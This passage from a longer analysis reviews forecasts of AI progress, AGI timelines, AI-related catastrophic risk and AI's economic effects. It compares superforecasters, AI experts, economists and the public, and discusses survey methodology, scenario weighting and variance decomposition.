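ForecastBench is an exception. In the panel's February 2026 report, superforecasters gave the earliest date for AI to beat superforecasters' score on the benchmark. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* explains that many of them didn't think beating it would mean much. They noted that the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024, and that many of the questions were about weather, sport and finance, where access to data matters more than judgement. They also noted that organisers kept testing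 new AI systems, so one would eventually beat the score by luck. These objections are sensible, although Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in playing down AI's success.

The early date of 2028 also looks more plausible so far than 2030 or 2033. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems have probably matched the superforecasters. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, dates the announcement to July 2026 and explains that parity here means a difference too small to detect statistically. AI has not yet beaten the superforecasters. The superforecasters were the specialists on this question because they know how forecasting contests work.

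The company leaders are harder to rank because they did not answer the panel's questions or give quantiles, so their public statements have to be interpreted first. Their best-known predictions, of human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, are also unresolved. They may have known more than outsiders about models still in development, but they had a commercial reason to predict fast progress whether or not they expected it.

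Todd isn't a neutral judge either, having argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030. But Todd admits mistakes in the review. Todd had forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025. Todd had also given only a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027.

Todd gives two reasons for these errors. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast a value halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misjudged how test scores rise. Progress that takes a score from 2% to 4% should next take it to about 8%, and later from 10% to 20%, but Todd had expected a rise more like 10% to 12%. Both mistakes are about how to extend a trend, which a careful forecaster could learn without knowing how to build an AI system.

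### What a fast year can show about expertise

When progress is rapid, anyone who expected it scores well, whatever their reason. Someone who knows nothing about AI could have doubled the experts' median forecasts, capped at 100%. This person would have forecast 100% for FrontierMath and 28% for LiveCodeBench Pro, closer to the outcome than the experts on both. On AI use at work, the doubled forecast of 8% would have been further from the outcome than the experts' 4%. Being closer on two of the three questions would make this person look like a better judge of AI than the experts, but the same method would fail badly in a slow year.

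The timing of the review also favours people who expected fast progress. A forecast that AI will score 75% by the end of 2030 proves too low as soon as an AI scores higher, but it can't prove too high until the end of 2030. Of the six forecasts in the table, only the one about work had reached its date when Todd wrote. For the most part, the others could only have been proved wrong by then if progress had been faster than forecast. This doesn't explain a miss as large as the one on FrontierMath, but counting the misses in 2026 exaggerates how often forecasters underestimated progress. Forecasts of little change also attract less attention when they come true. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected AI to have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and they were right.

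The outcomes also overlap heavily because better language models contributed to most of them, so the record since 2025 is closer to one surprise than to six separate ones. If the errors on six questions had a correlation of 0.6 between every pair, averaging them would reduce the effect of luck only as much as averaging 1.5 independent errors.

The 2022 tournament covered an earlier but fairly similar period, and the Forecasting Research Institute again found that superforecasters underestimated progress by more than specialists did. The two exercises make it more likely that knowing the field helped people expect fast progress in test scores, but they don't show that it helped people judge the consequences of that progress. An expert who forecasts FrontierMath scores well may still be wrong about employment, and questions about such consequences matter most to governments.

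The panel's results could eventually help distinguish experts who know more from those who simply expect fast progress. The organisers plan to repeat their questions from the second year on, and they ask the same people about 2027, 2030 and 2040. If the experts who were most accurate while progress was fast remain the most accurate when it slows, or on questions where the outcome is lower than people expect, their success came from more than a general expectation of speed.

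### How much the panel has changed its mind

In April and May 2026 the institute repeated a question from its first survey about how important AI will be by 2040. Panelists spread their probability over a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is on a par with the rise of humans. Among people who answered both times, the average expected level changed as follows:

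| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts and closed roughly half of the gap. Perhaps the experts had already expected some of the progress that surprised the superforecasters. Despite nine months of rapid progress, 11% of people lowered their forecast by more than one level, while about 15% raised it by as much. These answers came before the mathematical results of autumn 2026, which may have changed more minds.

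The same survey included a question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the institute defined as a commercial system that can do at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, better than nine out of ten professionals and at no more than five times the cost. The question again relied on a future vote, but this time respondents gave a probability. The median expert gave an 80% chance that before 2100 more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it will happen by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

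It would be easy to read 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI is 50% likely, but the date assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the two answers gives

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

or a 40% chance by 2050. To reach 50% overall, the conditional probability has to be 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%, which lies halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. That puts the even-odds date at about 2057. This is a rough calculation, because the medians of two separate questions need not fit together as one person's answers would, but the headline date is clearly too early as a summary of the whole forecast.

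### Forecasts of harm

A month later, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about dangers from AI. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster said 70% and the median member of the public 35%. The public, which also expected less progress in AI, expected less harm on this measure. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

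The institute also asked about the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years because of AI, with one estimate for a world of slow progress up to 2030 and another for a world of rapid progress. The overall figures appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026):

| Median expert forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
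| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Overall | 0.3% | 2% | |

The overall figure for 2030 is close to the 0.35% that the AI specialists gave in the 2022 tournament, but the figure for 2050 is less than half of their 5%. Some of the difference may come from how the tournament recruited its specialists.

These answers also hint at what the scenario question failed to measure. If every world without rapid progress were as safe as the slow one, an overall risk of 0.3% by 2030 would imply a probability of rapid progress of

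(0.3 − 0.08) / (1 − 0.08)

or about 24%. Worlds with moderate progress are presumably somewhat riskier than slow ones, so the implied probability should be lower than that. The same calculation for 2050 gives at most 25%. Both figures happen to be close to the 23% in the original report, but they combine medians from different questions, so they are no substitute for asking experts directly.

Some of the panel's forecasts about government will be easier to score. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, 2026, two days after the survey closed, the American government ordered the suspension of foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute ruled that the order did not count because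 Anthropic had already released the models.

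## Economists and AI specialists forecasting the economy

How much AI will change economic growth depends partly on what AI systems become able to do, which AI specialists study, and partly on how firms, workers and governments respond, which economists study. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked both groups about the American economy. Their survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and covered 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

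The survey took eight hours on average, and the organisers paid experts $100 an hour. Even so, only 147 (3%) of the 4,866 experts they contacted completed it, and 121 of those met the criteria for the final sample. With so few responses, the median view of everyone invited could be anything, whatever the respondents answered.

### Asking about AI and the economy separately

In conditional elicitation, organisers ask respondents how likely each of several scenarios is and what they forecast under each one. Karger and colleagues used slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, much as the monthly expert panel did. Respondents gave each scenario a probability, forecast growth and employment under each, and made an overall forecast that took all their beliefs into account.

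The organisers asked how likely each scenario was to be the most common choice of a panel of experts in 2030. This wording avoids the confusion between a probability and an expected vote share that affected the monthly panel. But the organisers also showed respondents the monthly panel's average answers, which may have anchored their own.

If an expert's answers fit together, the growth they expect overall is the average of their scenario forecasts, weighted by the probabilities:

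overall growth = Σ (probability of scenario × growth in scenario)

Two imaginary experts can reach the same total for opposite reasons:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A: probability | 20% | 40% | 40% | |
| Expert A: annual growth | 2.1% | 2.4% | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| Expert B: probability | 60% | 30% | 10% | |
| Expert B: annual growth | 1.9% | 2.6% | 5.8% | 2.5% |

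Expert A expects rapid AI progress but thinks it will have little effect on growth. Expert B thinks rapid progress is unlikely but would transform the economy. If the organisers asked only about overall growth, the two would seem to agree. If rapid progress then occurred, A would forecast growth of 2.8% and B 5.8%, and a government that had relied on their apparent agreement would not know which figure to plan for.

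### What each group expects

Economists and AI experts hardly differed in their forecasts of AI progress itself. On average, economists assigned a 39% probability to slow progress, 47% to moderate and 14% to rapid, while AI experts assigned 38%, 46% and 16%. Superforecasters gave rapid progress 13%, and the public gave it 18%.

These are the median forecasts of annual growth over the five years before each date. Growth over the most recent five years was about 2.4%.

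| Growth | 2030, overall | 2030, if rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The main measure of employment was the labour-force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6% at the start of 2025.

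| Participation | 2030, overall | 2030, if rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61.0% | 59.1% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 61.1% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 62.0% | 59.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 62.0% | 60.6% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Economists and AI experts differ most in their forecasts of economic growth in 2050 if AI progress is rapid. An economy that grows by 5.3% a year doubles in about 13 years, while one that grows by 3.5% takes about 20.

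In their written explanations, economists most often argued that new technologies take a long time to spread. Electricity and personal computers, for example, took decades to raise productivity measurably. Economists also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. Their overall forecast is less cautious than it looks, because most of the official and private forecasts Karger and colleagues compared it with were close to 2%.

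The overall figures are also medians, and a scenario with a 14% probability has little effect on a median. If an economist were sure that rapid progress would bring growth of 30% a year, their overall median would rise only to about the 58th percentile of their forecast for the other scenarios (0.5/0.86 ≈ 0.58), while their average would rise by about four percentage points. Even assuming rapid progress, though, the median economist saw only a 10% chance of growth above 7% in 2050.

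The study's best-known figure is that rapid AI progress would eliminate around 10 million jobs by 2050. Economists expected labor force participation to fall to 55.0% after rapid progress and 59.2% after slow progress. In an adult population of about 270 million, that 4.2-point difference is roughly 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues round down. But participation also falls when people stop working because they can afford to, so the difference may not all be lost jobs.

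### Do experts disagree about AI or about the economy?

Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, compared published forecasts and concluded that the main disagreement is about how fast AI will improve, not about the economics. Karger and colleagues tested this with a variance decomposition, which divides the total variation in a set of forecasts among its sources. The monthly panel's organisers had separated experts' own uncertainty from disagreement between experts. Karger and colleagues split each of these again, into a part about which scenario will happen and a part about growth within a scenario. These are the shares for economists' forecasts of growth up to 2030:

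| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Experts' own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Experts' own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% |

Most of the variation comes from each economist's own stated uncertainty. About 98% of the disagreement between economists is about growth within a scenario. The pattern is similar for participation in 2050, where disagreement within scenarios accounts for 39.7% of the variation and disagreement about the scenarios accounts for 0.2%.

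This seems to refute Cunningham, but the last share is so small partly because these economists expect AI to have modest effects. Disagreement about the scenarios contributes

(*s* × *g*)²

to the variance, where *s* is the standard deviation of the experts' probabilities for rapid progress, and *g* is the gap between average expected growth with rapid progress and without it. The published shares imply that *s* is about 0.08 and *g* about one percentage point, which gives roughly 0.006. If the economists had kept the same probabilities but expected rapid progress to add ten points to growth, the contribution would have been 0.64. That is nearly twice the 0.36 that comes from disagreement within scenarios.

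Cunningham could therefore be right about the people who publish forecasts, and Karger and colleagues could be right about the economists they surveyed. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts two prominent economists. Daron Acemoglu projects that AI will raise American productivity by 0.71% over ten years, while Anton Korinek's scenarios include growth of 18% a year. Karger and colleagues think such views are partly compatible because they are based on very different assumptions about AI systems. Few of the economists they surveyed expected anything like Korinek's fastest scenario.

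The decomposition also counts some disagreement about AI as disagreement about the economy, because it merges the slow and moderate scenarios. Economists disagreed most about the probability of the slow scenario, which a quarter of them put at 17% or less and another quarter at 60% or more. Merging the two matters little for 2030, because economists' growth forecasts for them were only 0.6 percentage points apart. By a rough calculation, separating them would shift only one or two percentage points of the total variation from disagreement about the economy to disagreement about AI.

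The problem is worse for 2050 because the scenarios stop in 2030. Two economists who both assume slow progress until 2030 may expect very different AI systems 20 years later. If their 2050 growth forecasts differ for that reason, the decomposition still treats the difference as economic. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that people may have imagined different things under the same label, but found the written reasons broadly consistent.

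### Answers that do not fit together

Asking people for a forecast under each scenario lets organisers check whether their answers are consistent, because an overall forecast has to lie between the lowest and highest scenario forecasts. If someone forecasts growth of 2%, 2.5% and 3.5% under the three scenarios, an overall forecast of 4% would be inconsistent.

The organisers ran seven checks, some of them meant to catch typing errors or unusual answers that might still be sincere. They invited experts and superforecasters to revise any answers that failed. Afterwards they excluded only answers that still broke the rule about the range. These are the numbers of people they excluded from the forecasts for 2030:

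| | Surveyed | Excluded on growth | Excluded on participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 3 | 6 |
| AI experts | 52 | 5 | 4 |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 3 | 1 |
| Public | 401 | 106 | 133 |

The public's failure rate was much higher, but the comparison is unfair because the organisers did not invite members of the public to correct their answers. The rate still shows that a large minority of people give contradictory answers to such questions when nobody points out the contradiction.

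Another check compared each overall forecast with the weighted average of the scenario forecasts. This is the most direct test of whether the answers are consistent, but the published rule is very lenient because it flags an answer only if the gap is more than five times the overall forecast. Someone who forecast 2.5% growth overall would pass even if their other answers implied 14%, and no plausible answer about participation could fail.

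The revisions and exclusions changed the results only slightly. Economists' median forecast for growth by 2030 under rapid progress fell from 3.5% to 3.3%, and their overall forecast stayed at 2.5%.

The organisers had to exclude more forecasts for the variance decomposition. A person who thinks rapid progress is fairly likely, and that it would change growth a lot, should be very unsure about growth overall. Some people gave overall ranges so narrow that the calculation produced a negative variance for the other scenarios, which is impossible. In the detailed results, the organisers dropped 6% to 16% of economists' forecasts and 22% to 42% of the public's, depending on the question. The main text puts the range for economists at 11% to 21%. These exclusions may have biased the result, because they are most likely to remove people who think the AI scenario matters a lot.

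Reweighting had a larger effect than the coherence checks. The economists who took part were less experienced and more often European than those the organisers had invited, so the reweighting counted experienced and North American economists more heavily. This lowered the growth forecast for 2050 under rapid progress from 4.0% to 3.5%, and the participation forecast from 58% to 55%. That three-point drop in participation is about eight million people, nearly as many as the 10 million in the headline. The weighted forecasts may well be closer to what all the invited economists would have said, but they depend heavily on a few respondents.

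### Should each field answer only its own part?

Organisers could take the probabilities of the scenarios from AI experts and the growth forecasts from economists. The published results allow a rough test. These are the growth rates for 2050 that come from combining each group's average probabilities with each group's median scenario forecasts:

| | Economists' growth forecasts | AI experts' growth forecasts |
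|---|---|---|
| Economists' probabilities | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| AI experts' probabilities | 2.6% | 3.7% |

(Medians do not combine exactly, so these figures differ somewhat from the overall forecasts that the groups gave.)

Economists and AI specialists give almost the same forecasts about AI, but their forecasts about the economy differ by about one percentage point. Having AI specialists forecast AI and economists forecast the economy would therefore mean adopting the economists' view. That would be sensible if economists understood what they were assuming. Someone who compares AI with electricity is thinking of a tool that people have to learn to use. In the rapid scenario, AI systems do research and manage companies, so they might speed up their own adoption. An economist needs to know something about AI to judge whether the comparison still holds.

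As with cyber risk, both halves of the question draw on more than one field. The AI specialists' half, progress by 2030, depends on investment, electricity and chip supply as well as research, and economists may be better at forecasting the first three.

Dividing the work would also hide connections between a person's answers. About a quarter of the economists expected growth of at least 5% by 2030 if AI progress was rapid. That group's median forecast for labour force participation in 2050 under rapid progress was 46.6%, compared with 58% for the other economists. Those who expected fast growth also tended to expect more people to leave work. Organisers who gave the two questions to different people could not have found this, and might have combined one group's forecast of fast growth with another's forecast of stable employment.

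It would be better for everyone to answer every part, and for organisers to publish forecasts that combine parts from different groups alongside each group's own forecasts. They could also have the groups exchange reasons before giving final answers, as in the IDEA procedure. An AI specialist could then explain what a system in the rapid scenario would be able to do, and an economist could explain what usually delays the use of a new technology.

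Organisers can also test how well each group knows the other's subject. Karger and colleagues included five quiz questions on AI and robotics, covering topics such as the length of software tasks AI can complete. They also asked for forecasts of unemployment and inflation in March 2026 and of growth during 2026. These forecasting questions could serve as seed questions for the economic part, with the usual limits of short-range questions.

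The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study, raises the possibility that AI experts will prove more accurate than economists by 2030. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, examined the evidence available by about June 2026 and found that AI's effects on employment and productivity still appeared small. Every group had expected little overall change by 2030, so this finding does not yet show which is more accurate.

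Economists' opinions may also be changing. When the monthly panel answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026, its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main study, but forecast similar growth. In July, hundreds of economists called for immediate action, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). This is consistent with the survey, since a 14% chance of rapid progress could justify preparing for it even if ordinary growth is the most likely outcome.

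The main disagreement between economists and AI experts may remain unresolved. Both groups gave the same overall forecast for growth by 2030, and they differ mostly about what would follow rapid AI progress. Those forecasts can be scored only if rapid progress happens, and the economists gave an 86% chance that it will not happen by 2030.
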